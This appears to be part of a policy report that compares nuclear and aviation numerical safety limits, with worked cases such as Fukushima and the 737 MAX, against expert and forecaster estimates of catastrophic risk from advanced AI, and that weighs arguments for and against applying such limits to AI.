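HSE fixes one point on such a line. It regards a major industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. This limit, the most widely quoted British figure for large accidents, began as a political judgment about a cluster of oil, gas and chemical plants on Canvey Island in the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable.

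The simplest way to extend the limit to larger accidents is to make an accident ten times rarer each time the death toll grows tenfold. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a line with a slope of −1. The frequency F multiplied by the number of deaths N then stays constant:

F × N = (1/5,000) × 50 = 0.01, so F = 0.01/N

The Delphi study sets its threshold for catastrophe at a million deaths. For that many deaths, F is 0.01 divided by a million, or 1 in 100 million a year. This figure is an extrapolation, not HSE's own, because an accident at Canvey Island could not have killed a million people. HSE also warns that its criteria may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

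Dams have their own guidelines. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which Saeri and colleagues cite, sees a stronger case for action when a dam's yearly chance of failure is above 1 in 10,000, or when its expected loss is above 0.001 lives a year. The second test also gives a line with a slope of −1, but ten times lower than the British one:

| Deaths | British limit, extended | Dam guideline, extended |
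|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 50,000 a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion |

The dam line is lower than the British one but isn't simply a stricter version of it. HSE counts all accidents with at least N deaths, while the dam test multiplies the chance of failure by the deaths expected from it. Also, crossing the dam line strengthens the case for repairs but doesn't make the dam illegal.

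The slope makes an even bigger difference. In its 1980 proposal, the NRC's advisory committee raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident killing 100 people counted as much as 251 deaths in separate accidents. Applying the same power to the British starting point lowers the limit for a million deaths from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 700 million. A slope of −2, which expresses much stronger aversion to large accidents, lowers it to 1 in 2 trillion. All three lines give the same limit at 50 deaths. An extrapolation to a million deaths therefore depends mostly on how much worse people think one huge accident is than many small ones, and we can't infer that from the Canvey Island decision.

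British regulators set a tighter limit for nuclear sites than for chemical plants. Nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more people, including through later cancers, should happen less than once in 100,000 years, and preferably less than once in 10 million. The HSE's line for chemical plants, extended to accidents of this size, would allow one every 10,000 years.

### Showing that a reactor meets its target

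Operators estimate these frequencies using probabilistic risk assessment, which multiplies the chances of successive steps, as the staged models of AI misuse do. To take invented numbers, suppose a large cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. If the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, this sequence damages the core once in 100,000 years. If the containment then fails one time in ten, the sequence causes a large release once in a million years. Analysts add up thousands of such sequences and compare the totals with the targets. For example, EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for a British reactor compares its results with targets set at the broadly acceptable level.

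Regulators don't rely on the total risk alone, for reasons the advisory committee gave in 1980. It thought an operator would struggle to prove with much confidence that large-scale melting was far rarer than 1 in 10,000 a year, given sabotage, earthquakes and failures that affect several systems at once. It therefore wanted separate limits on how often a core melts and how often the containment fails after a melt. Without them, an operator with an optimistic estimate for the core could claim that it hardly needed a containment.

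This is part of *defence in depth*, the practice of having several barriers so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them, or on any one number. The committee also supported a rule that a single problem should use up no more than about a tenth of any risk limit, which leaves room for problems nobody has thought of.

Someone other than the operator then has to check the work. A British company can't run a nuclear installation without a licence from ONR, and a licence requires a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the plant is safe. A draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) asks operators to be open about the uncertainties and weaknesses in the case. The operator writes and owns the case, and ONR can refuse permission if it finds the case unconvincing.

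### Five melted cores

The world's commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. If each had exactly met the American core-damage target, about two core melts would be expected over that time. Five cores melted in the three best-known accidents alone: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Smaller partial meltdowns also occurred, including two at Saint-Laurent in France.

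| Event | Expected at the US target | Observed in the three accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 2 | 5 reactors, at 3 sites |
| Large early release | 0.2 | 4 reactors at most, at 2 sites |

If the three sites count as three accidents, the record is consistent with the target. When the average is two, chance alone would produce three or more accidents about one time in three. If the five reactors had melted independently, the chance of five or more meltdowns would be about 5%.

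The record fits operators' calculations much less well. Many put a reactor's chance of core damage at a few in 100,000 a year. At 2 in 100,000, the expected number of accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be 0.4, and the chance of three or more would be less than 1%. This is a good reason to doubt that the world's reactors as a whole have been as safe as the best calculations suggest. It doesn't prove that today's calculations are wrong, because much of the record comes from older plants, and the Chernobyl design lacked the containment that Western regulators required.

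The releases are harder to count. The containment at Three Mile Island kept in most of the radioactive material. At Fukushima, many people nearby had left before the largest releases, so those releases may not qualify as "early". More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, a disaster that the American objectives on deaths don't measure.

Even if no reactor had ever had a large release in 20,000 reactor-years, this would only show with 95% confidence that the rate was below about one per 6,700 reactor-years. The target is 15 times lower, so regulators have to rely on calculations for the rarest accidents, and the assumptions behind those calculations matter a great deal.

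### What the calculations missed at Fukushima

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off the plant's outside power, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant, which its owner, TEPCO, had prepared for waves of about 6 metres. The water flooded generators, electrical panels and batteries. Without power to cool them, three reactors melted within days.

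If core damage at each reactor were an independent event with a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of those three melting in the same year would be 1 in a trillion. But one large wave could disable all three, which is called a common-cause failure, so the actual chance was roughly the chance of such a wave. Engineers saved the fifth and sixth reactors with an air-cooled generator at the sixth that stayed dry and kept working. Because it differed from the other backups, it was more useful than several identical generators sharing a basement.

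The Fukushima accident was a failure of oversight as well as calculation. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but the company did not act on the result in time. Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012, a parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. Japan then set up a separate regulator. A numerical limit offers little protection if nobody can force a company to act on a worrying estimate.

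The American target limits core damage to 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor, so a site with six reactors exactly at the target would have core damage about once in 1,700 years on average.

For the roughly 420 reactors operating worldwide, the average would be:

420 × 1/10,000 = 0.042 core-damage accidents a year, or one every 24 years

The release target of 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year allows one large early release somewhere in the world every 240 years. A core melt every few decades would not have surprised the people who proposed the core-melt target of 1 in 10,000. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, arrived at the same figure in 1981. It wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen no more than about once in several decades across the expected number of reactors. Designers of newer reactors have generally aimed for a core-melt frequency of 1 in 100,000.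 If their calculations are right, core melts would be rarer even in a fleet several times as large.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026. He accused the commission of guarding against remote risks without enough regard for the cost. He also told it to reconsider the rule that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable", which is similar to ALARP. In January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright moved to drop that rule for the Department of Energy's own activities.

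The order also questioned the *linear no-threshold model*, in which every dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Most people exposed in a large accident would receive small doses. If the NRC treated these doses as harmless, the calculated number of cancer deaths would fall, and a reactor could meet the cancer objective more easily without becoming safer. The targets for core damage and large early release would not be affected, because they are based on how often events occur in the plant.

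In June 2025, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners. Supporters of the changes argue that excessive caution has kept the United States dependent on dirtier power stations that kill more people. The advisory committee's old comparison with coal partly supports this argument. But commissioners who can be fired for disagreeing with the president are less free to refuse a licence, and the 2011 Fukushima accident showed Japan how important that freedom is.

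## How aviation sets and checks its limit on catastrophic failure

Aircraft designers work to a limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. British officials arrived at the figure in the 1960s while writing the safety standard for Concorde, and regulators still use it. Nobody can test an aircraft long enough to confirm that it meets the limit, which means much of the assurance has to come from other sources.

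### From one in a million to one in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the history in its guidance to manufacturers. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the British officials started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight-hours. They roughly estimated that hazards in aircraft systems, such as hydraulics or flight controls, caused a tenth of these accidents, and reasoned that Concorde's systems should do no worse. They then divided the result among 100 possible failures:

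1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10 million per flight-hour, for all system failures together

1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight-hour, for each one

The officials took the last step for convenience, because checking the total would have meant analysing every hazard numerically and adding up the results, which they thought onerous and somewhat impractical. They instead assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) follows the same steps in its own guidance, and its *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* states that the figure of 100 was assumed "arbitrarily".

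The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are uncertain. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended total risk, while one with 100 conditions, most of them far below the limit, would have much less than intended. The British officials based their limit on the accident rate of their day and asked that new aircraft not make it worse, whereas Starr based his upper limit for nuclear power on the risks people accept in routine life.

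### One failure condition of one aircraft type

A *failure condition* is a dangerous state, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, caused by one or more failures or errors. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit applies to each catastrophic condition separately, as an average over all the hours that all aircraft of the type will ever fly.

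Writers on AI sometimes give the limit a wider meaning. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, equivalent to one per 114,155 plane-years. In the regulators' derivation, that frequency is the allowance for a single failure condition, and the allowance for all system failures together is a hundred times as large. The FAA also says that its numbers are not accident-rate goals.

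The FAA's standard is that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure condition to occur during the life of an aircraft type. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 50,000 hours, for a total of 50 million hours. At the limit of one in a billion per flight hour, the expected number of occurrences is 0.05, so any particular condition will probably never occur. If the type has 100 such conditions, all at the limit, the expected total is five. The FAA also accepts calculated figures up to about three times the limit, because data on how often components fail are seldom precise.

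Several common causes of crashes are outside the calculation:

- **Pilots and mechanics.** The FAA considers it infeasible to put a probability on their errors. If a warning is recognisable and the response isn't too much work, an analyst may assume that the crew responds correctly.
- **Weather.** Storms and ice count when they combine with a failure. A storm that brings down an aircraft in perfect working order is not a failure condition.
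- **Sabotage and attack.** The FAA's definition of external events excludes intentional acts. An Azerbaijan Airlines jet crashed in December 2024, killing 38 people, after Russian air-defence fire damaged it. No manufacturer's safety assessment would have counted that risk.
- **Some parts of the aircraft.** Separate rules cover the strength of the wings and engines that burst. Evacuation slides are exempt because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate a probability.

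### The limit across the world's airlines

Airlines operate roughly 40 million flights a year. If these average two hours, the world fleet flies about 80 million hours, which gives the following yearly totals:

| Rate per flight-hour | What it covers | Expected events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | One failure condition, if every aircraft has it | 0.08, or one every 12.5 years |
| 1 in 10 million | All catastrophic system failures | 8 |
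| 1 in a million | Serious accidents at the rate the British assumed | 80 |

Eight crashes a year from system failures alone would be a poor record today. EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025) lists 14 fatal accidents in 2024, three in Europe and 11 elsewhere, with 304 deaths. If system failures still caused a tenth of accidents, they would account for one or two of the 14. Airliners therefore seem to be several times safer than the limit requires, though the comparison is rough because serious accidents are not always fatal and one year's count is partly luck.

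Repeating the British derivation with 14 accidents in 80 million hours would give a limit of about one in 6 billion. The FAA has kept the old figure because it is satisfied with the safety that manufacturers achieve in service.

### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that a perfect test record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

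e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = 3.0 and λ = 3/n

After n hours with no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3/n per hour. Showing that the rate is below one per billion hours therefore takes three billion hours without a failure. Ten test aircraft flying day and night would need about 34,000 years. The whole world fleet would need 37 years, and airlines would have retired many of the aircraft by then. A single failure would make the test even longer.

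Two papers from 1993 showed how little testing can do to confirm that software meets the limit on catastrophic failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the limit per hour. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

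The two NASA researchers also asked whether testers could save time by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. For a much slower system, which testers could run at a thousand times its normal speed, testing would still take decades.

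Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that someone who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only about even odds of surviving another 1,000. A claim about a billion hours of operation therefore has to rest almost entirely on other evidence.

Concorde shows how little a clean record can prove. It carried passengers for 24 years without a fatal accident, but the fleet was small and flew only about 250,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, its true rate could have been as high as 12 fatal accidents per million hours. In July 2000 a Concorde ran over a strip of metal on a Paris runway, a tyre burst, debris ruptured a fuel tank, and 113 people died in the crash.

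European regulators have long accepted these limits. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), the forerunner of EASA, wrote in *System Design and Analysis* that where one part's failure would be catastrophic, a record of no such failures "can never be enough" to show that such a failure is extremely improbable. The JAA also considered the numerical method not directly applicable to software, because nobody can count the errors that remain after testing. Regulators instead examine how developers specify, write and check the code, and demand more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

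### Multiplying rates that airlines can measure

For hardware, engineers can estimate a one-in-a-billion risk by combining the rates of failures that are common enough to count. For example, regulators have let twin-engine airliners on ocean routes fly up to three hours from the nearest airport if their engines shut down in flight no more than about once in 50,000 hours. Airlines can check that rate because a fleet of 100 such aircraft flies hundreds of thousands of engine-hours a year.

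Either engine might fail first, so the chance of a first failure is 2 in 50,000 per hour. The chance that the other engine then fails during a three-hour diversion is 3 in 50,000. Multiplying these chances gives 2.4 in a billion per hour for the remotest part of the route, which is within the FAA's factor of three.

The multiplication works only if the engines fail independently. In January 2008, both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 lost thrust just before landing at Heathrow because ice had restricted their fuel supply. Everyone survived. The engines used the same fuel, flew through the same cold air and had the same design of heat exchanger. If one in a thousand first failures had a cause that also stopped the second engine, this would add 40 in a billion to the risk of losing both, far more than the 2.4 in a billion from independent failures.

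The FAA's design rules offer some protection against such mistakes. A designer has to assume that any single part will fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. A manufacturer therefore can't justify a part whose failure would be catastrophic by calculating that it will almost never fail. The FAA also counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the designer can show that they are independent. Designers separate duplicate wires and pipes so that one fire or burst component can't disable both, and they add monitors that show when a backup has failed.

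These rules work best for dangers that somebody has thought of. Investigators find many of the others. After the Heathrow accident, in which nobody died, British investigators and Boeing reproduced the ice blockage in a laboratory. Rolls-Royce then removed the hazard by redesigning the heat exchanger for every aircraft with that engine.

Manufacturers also avoid much uncertainty by changing their designs little. For simple systems that closely resemble proven ones, the FAA may accept engineering judgment and a good service record instead of a numerical analysis. The designer of a truly new system must prove much more with less evidence.

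### Downer's case that other industries can't copy this

In *Rational Accidents* (2024), John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, uses this practice to argue that every test and calculation depends on judgments about which conditions matter and how closely the test resembles real use. He argues that some of those judgments will be wrong even when competent people make them carefully. He calls the resulting disasters rational accidents because they can happen without anyone behaving unreasonably.

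One of his cases is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost part of its cabin roof in flight in 1988. A flight attendant died. Engineers had expected any tear in the fuselage to stop at the next strengthened section. But many tiny fatigue cracks had joined up along a row of rivets, and the roof came away in one piece.

New airliners are usually extremely reliable, although tests this fallible shouldn't allow engineers to know that in advance. Downer attributes this to the new airliners' resemblance to old ones. Airlines have flown jets of broadly similar design for decades, crashes have exposed errors in engineers' assumptions, and manufacturers have changed so little at a time that most of the lessons still apply. For example, manufacturers used composite materials sparingly for decades, even though these materials promised lighter aircraft.

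Downer doubts that operators of other dangerous technologies can achieve reliability in the same way, because they have fewer machines, their designs vary more, and society can't tolerate the accidents they would need to learn from. For example, the world's nuclear reactors have run for 20,000 reactor-years, or about 175 million hours. Airlines fly that many hours in a little over two years.

*Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) answers the statistical half of this argument, though not in reply to Downer's book. It starts from the possibility that a program contains no faults. If an assessor is justifiably 90% confident of that, the program has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it runs, and no billion-hour test is necessary. Failure-free service then raises the confidence further. The initial 90% is difficult to justify, however.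 An assessor would probably point to similar programs that were developed with the same care and had never failed, which again means relying on a service record.

The Boeing 777 fits Downer's argument less well. In 1995 the FAA allowed it to fly up to three hours from an airport as soon as it entered service, relying on an unusually demanding test programme instead of the usual experience carrying passengers. European regulators at first allowed only two hours. The 777 went on to have an excellent record, so testing can replace some service experience. But Boeing and its engine suppliers used decades of experience with similar aircraft to decide what to test.

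Electric air taxis will provide less of that help. EASA plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. If Downer is right, a calculation that an air taxi meets the limit deserves much less trust than the same calculation for a conventional airliner.

### How the 737 MAX passed its assessment

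The Boeing 737 MAX was the latest version of an aircraft that first flew in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. This made the new model feel more like its predecessor and helped Boeing avoid costly retraining for pilots. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the nose to the oncoming air.

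In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading led MCAS to push down a Lion Air plane's nose repeatedly until the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines plane in March 2019, killing 157 people.

Boeing's critical mistake was classifying an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, before anyone multiplied any probabilities. The FAA's guidelines allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight-hours, and the ban on catastrophic single failures does not apply to it. Boeing chose this category because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. If Boeing had classified the activation as catastrophic, relying on one sensor would have broken the rules, however reliable the sensor was.

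An invented example shows how much depended on the pilots. Suppose the sensor misleads the software once in 100,000 flight-hours:

| How often pilots fail to recover | Crashes per flight-hour | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Never | None | Within it |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 1 in a billion | Equal to it |
| 1 time in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 100 times higher |
| 2 times in 3 | 1 in 150,000 | Nearly 7,000 times higher |

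The last row matches what happened in service, although three cases are far too few to give a reliable rate. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The design would have met the catastrophic limit only if pilots handled 9,999 out of 10,000 such failures. The analysis left out this number because the FAA considers numbers of that kind impossible to estimate.

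Boeing had some warning that its assumption was wrong. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing later made MCAS considerably more powerful at low speeds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of unwanted activation had not reproduced a faulty sensor. In the real flights, the bad reading also set off several alarms, which distracted the crews. Before the first crash, Boeing had not told most pilots that MCAS existed.

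The MAX case also complicates the argument for gradual change. The aircraft was a modest revision of a proven model, and its similarity to that model made a powerful new function easier to overlook.

After the first MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 more crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. If each aircraft flew 75,000 hours, that is about 4 crashes per 100 million flight-hours, or 40 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The FAA still let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

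In 2020 Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly, and the 2024 guidance follows that instruction. Manufacturers should now verify that crews will recognise a warning, and consider what happens if they respond late or wrongly. But an analyst may still treat the pilots' response as certain once specialists judge that the warning is clear and the workload reasonable.

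## Deciding whether nuclear and aviation limits apply to advanced AI

The Delphi panel estimated a 12% chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years even with pragmatic mitigations, or about 2.5% a year. Those mitigations cut the yearly risk by just under half, from 4.7%. The British societal-risk line, extended to accidents that kill a million people, allows a risk of 1 in 100 million a year. Meeting it would require cutting the remaining risk by a factor of about 2.5 million.

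Neither number behind that gap is very solid. The 2.5% comes from averaging survey answers that cover deaths, financial losses and political collapse, and the 1 in 100 million is extrapolated from a decision about industrial plants on one island in the Thames.

### How far the gap shrinks

The panel did not separately estimate the chance of a million deaths. If only one in a hundred of the catastrophes its members had in mind would kill that many people, the yearly chance is 0.025%, still 25,000 times the limit. A rough interpolation between the answers forecasters gave in 2026 for 50 deaths and for 800 million deaths puts the yearly chance between 0.14% and 0.6%.

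The lowest figure comes from a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance that AI would kill about 800 million people by 2030. Their chance of AI killing a million or more people must be at least that high, since it includes that outcome. Spread over eight years, 0.01% is about 1 in 80,000 a year, or 1,250 times the limit.

The limit may be too strict for this comparison because it applies to one industrial site, while the estimates cover all the AI in the world. Treating the world's AI as one site gives absurd results for small accidents. Extended down to a single death, the same line would allow one fatal accident a century, but crashes involving driver-assistance software have already killed far more people than that. If society allowed AI as much risk as 1,000 industrial sites combined, the limit for a million deaths would be 1 in 100,000 a year.

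| Estimate | Chance per year | Times over the limit for one site | Times over the limit for 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel, with mitigations, any catastrophe | 2.5% | 2.5 million | 2,500 |
| 2026 forecasters, rapid progress, a million deaths | 0.6% | 600,000 | 600 |
| 2026 forecasters, slow progress, a million deaths | 0.14% | 140,000 | 140 |
| 2022 superforecasters, minimum for a million deaths | 1 in 80,000 | 1,250 | 1.25 |

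The risk exceeds the limit in every row, though only slightly in the last. That row gives a minimum, so the superforecasters' actual estimate for a million deaths was presumably higher.

The survey format also inflates the gap. Respondents who divided their 100 points in whole numbers had to give a catastrophe either 0% or at least 1%, and 1% over five years is already 200,000 times the limit for one site. The responses can be used to compare the 24 risks, but they could hardly have shown that any of them met a limit of 1 in 100 million.

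Money changes the picture much more. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, and Belarus put its own losses from Chernobyl at $235 billion over 30 years. Both accidents were therefore catastrophes by the panel's threshold of $100 billion. Two in about 70 years of commercial nuclear power is a rate of 2.9% a year, or about 13% over five years, slightly worse than the panel's 12%. Two events can't give a precise rate, but Thompson's remark that the nuclear industry would treat such a risk as intolerable is easier to defend for a million deaths than for a $100 billion loss. (Thompson could answer that people did *not* tolerate those accidents. Japan shut down all its reactors for a time, and Germany closed its own for good.)

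### Why AI might deserve the same limits

Saeri and colleagues write that the risk remaining after mitigation would be "an unacceptable level under most risk-governance frameworks". They cite American dam-safety guidelines for this, not nuclear or aviation rules. Dams are a reasonable comparison, since a failure can kill thousands of people who had no say in building the dam. If every AI catastrophe killed a million people, a yearly chance of 2.5% would mean 25,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 0.001 in the dam guideline.

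Campos and colleagues treat the norms of other industries as a default and say that a developer that departs from them should justify this in writing, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis. It isn't obvious how strict the resulting limits would be, since their own example of a tolerance is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

Khlaaf and Myers West leave less room for exceptions. They argue that safety-critical and defence systems must meet established limits and that "foundation models are no exception", meaning the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. They also reject average human performance as a substitute limit, because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people do. But their argument doesn't easily support the comparison with the Delphi figures, because they call "existential"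 AI risk speculative and focus on particular uses, such as software that supports military decisions.

Part of the case is about consent, which is also part of the reason British limits are stricter for the public than for workers. The Delphi panel rated AI users and the affected public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all 24 risks, but as moderately responsible at most for dealing with them. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, asked in an interview what gives anyone the right to risk human extinction "without asking us" (Whitworth, 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also compares AI with aviation, for a general audience. It asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation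 of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

Russell also argues from irreversibility, comparing superintelligent AI to an aircraft that the whole world boards and that never lands, so it has to work forever without a trial flight. Airlines and nuclear operators learned much of what they know by investigating accidents. Nobody could investigate an accident that caused human extinction, which is a reason to set a stricter limit for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

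Russell proposes a limit for extinction of between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year, and he told Whitworth that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. He didn't give the period behind that multiple, but it is consistent with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, or about 10% over a century. He started from an acceptable meltdown risk of 1 in 10 million a year, which is a thousand times stricter than the American target for core damage. Starting from the American target and keeping the same ratio between meltdown and extinction would have given a limit of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year.

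Russell gave a better argument for the same figure in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the risk should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards, and put the acceptable level near 1 in 100 million a year. This resembles Starr's lower target for nuclear power, which was also based on natural hazards, and it doesn't depend on people's views of nuclear meltdowns.

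### A technology without a fixed use

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a standard definition in which a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A nuclear reactor has one design, one site and one purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model can't name the application, because customers may use the same model to write poetry or to look for security holes in a bank's software.

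*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Governments regulated wiring, appliances and power stations, but none set a yearly limit on catastrophes from electricity. The physicist Michael Nielsen makes a similar point about fire, which societies control through materials, surveillance and institutions rather than by making matches safe (quoted by the blogger nescio13 in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future*, 2026).

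Regulators could respond by limiting particular uses. For example, software that controls part of a power grid should meet the grid's standards, whatever else the underlying model can do. Regulators could also limit a model's total risk and require its developer to analyse the few ways it might kill very large numbers of people. Comparing AI to fire is consistent with this, because societies with excellent fire codes still license the makers of explosives, and a model that could help someone build a pathogen is more like explosives than matches.

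### Attackers who adapt and disasters that haven't happened

Nuclear and aviation limits deal mainly with accidents, not deliberate attacks. Publishing the chance that a pipe breaks doesn't change that chance, but if an AI company publishes that its filter misses one dangerous request in a thousand, attackers will look for requests that get through and share them. A nuclear-style numerical limit would therefore leave out much of the Delphi category "weapons and cyberattacks".

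Nuclear regulators do account for attackers. The NRC specifies the kind of armed assault that a plant must be able to repel, and checks the guards with mock attacks. It doesn't need to estimate how often real attacks will happen. Regulators could similarly require AI companies to withstand a red team with specified skills, time and money. The test would measure how good the defence was against such an attacker, but not how many such attackers exist.

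AI's lack of a record of catastrophes is a weaker objection to applying these limits. Nuclear and aviation engineers can't confirm their limits from accident records either, so they multiply the measured failure rates of parts. This is harder for AI because the rates can change with each model. A pump fails about as often this year as last year, but the rate at which jailbreaks succeed against one model is little guide to the rate for the next. Developers can repeat the measurement for each model, as Anthropic did when it retrained its biology filter. They would then be in the position of a manufacturer with a truly new aircraft system, from whom the FAA expects more evidence than usual.

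### A limit for extinction

An accident at a chemical plant can kill only the people within its reach. The worst outcomes from AI aren't confined to one area, so a limit set for a million deaths doesn't settle what the limit should be for a billion. Extending the British line to eight billion deaths would allow one such event every 800 billion years, which is nearly 60 times the age of the universe. Asteroids alone may threaten humanity about once in 100 million years, so the extended line would require the risk from AI to be about 8,000 times lower than the risk from asteroids.

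Russell's comparison with natural hazards offers a sensible basis for deciding how low a limit on AI risk needs to be. A risk far below the background risk from natural hazards would make almost no difference to humanity's chances of survival, so there is little point in demanding a lower one. A regulator would still need separate limits for smaller disasters. NDTV reports that Russell has asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk "for each type of consequence".

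### Whether the probabilities can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor made a more basic objection in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction by AI from past cases, as insurers do with car crashes, because no set of past cases resembles it. Nor can anyone calculate it from theory, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path, because no comparable theory describes how AI will develop. That leaves personal judgment, and nobody can check a forecaster's skill at judging events this rare. They also argue that a liberal state can't legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This conflicts with Russell's argument, since each side says the other would impose a contested judgment on everyone.

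Such estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The researchers who ran the 2022 tournament also asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples of rare events such as death by lightning. These medians differ by a factor of 750,000, which is more than the gap between the 2026 forecasters' estimates and the British line. Specialists' answers may vary less with the format, but the Delphi panel never gave its estimates as odds in this way.

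The objection has less force against the Delphi study than against estimates of extinction. Many of the catastrophes the panel considered are far smaller than extinction, and by 2030 they will either have happened or not. For some, such as losses from cybercrime, forecasters can start from past data. Saeri and colleagues accept that misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation have no base rates, and they describe all their figures as summaries of belief rather than "calibrated real-world frequencies". The comparison with nuclear and aviation safety limits is therefore weakest for dangerous capabilities, which ranked first among the risks.

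Russell largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the evidence. When asked in his testimony for a reliable percentage, he said that giving one was very difficult, partly because "we don't understand how these systems work". He concluded that nobody has reason to believe the risk is anywhere near as low as 1 in 100 million. The two sides disagree less about how likely a catastrophe is than about who should bear the burden of proof when the risk is unknown. In nuclear power and aviation the applicant bears it, because a regulator can refuse a licence without proving that the design is dangerous. It is reasonable to worry that applying this rule to every imaginable danger would let anyone block a technology by describing a disaster. A regulator could avoid this by requiring some evidence of a route to harm before applying the rule. Such evidence exists for some routes, such as the test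 results that led several companies to add biological safeguards in 2025.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) take a position in between. They concede that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give only a very broad range, but still recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin for error. Righetti's estimate for AI-assisted epidemics suggests how large that margin might need to be. His central figure is 1% a year and his range goes up to 13%, so a developer who wanted to be safe across the whole range would have to plan for a risk 13 times the central one.

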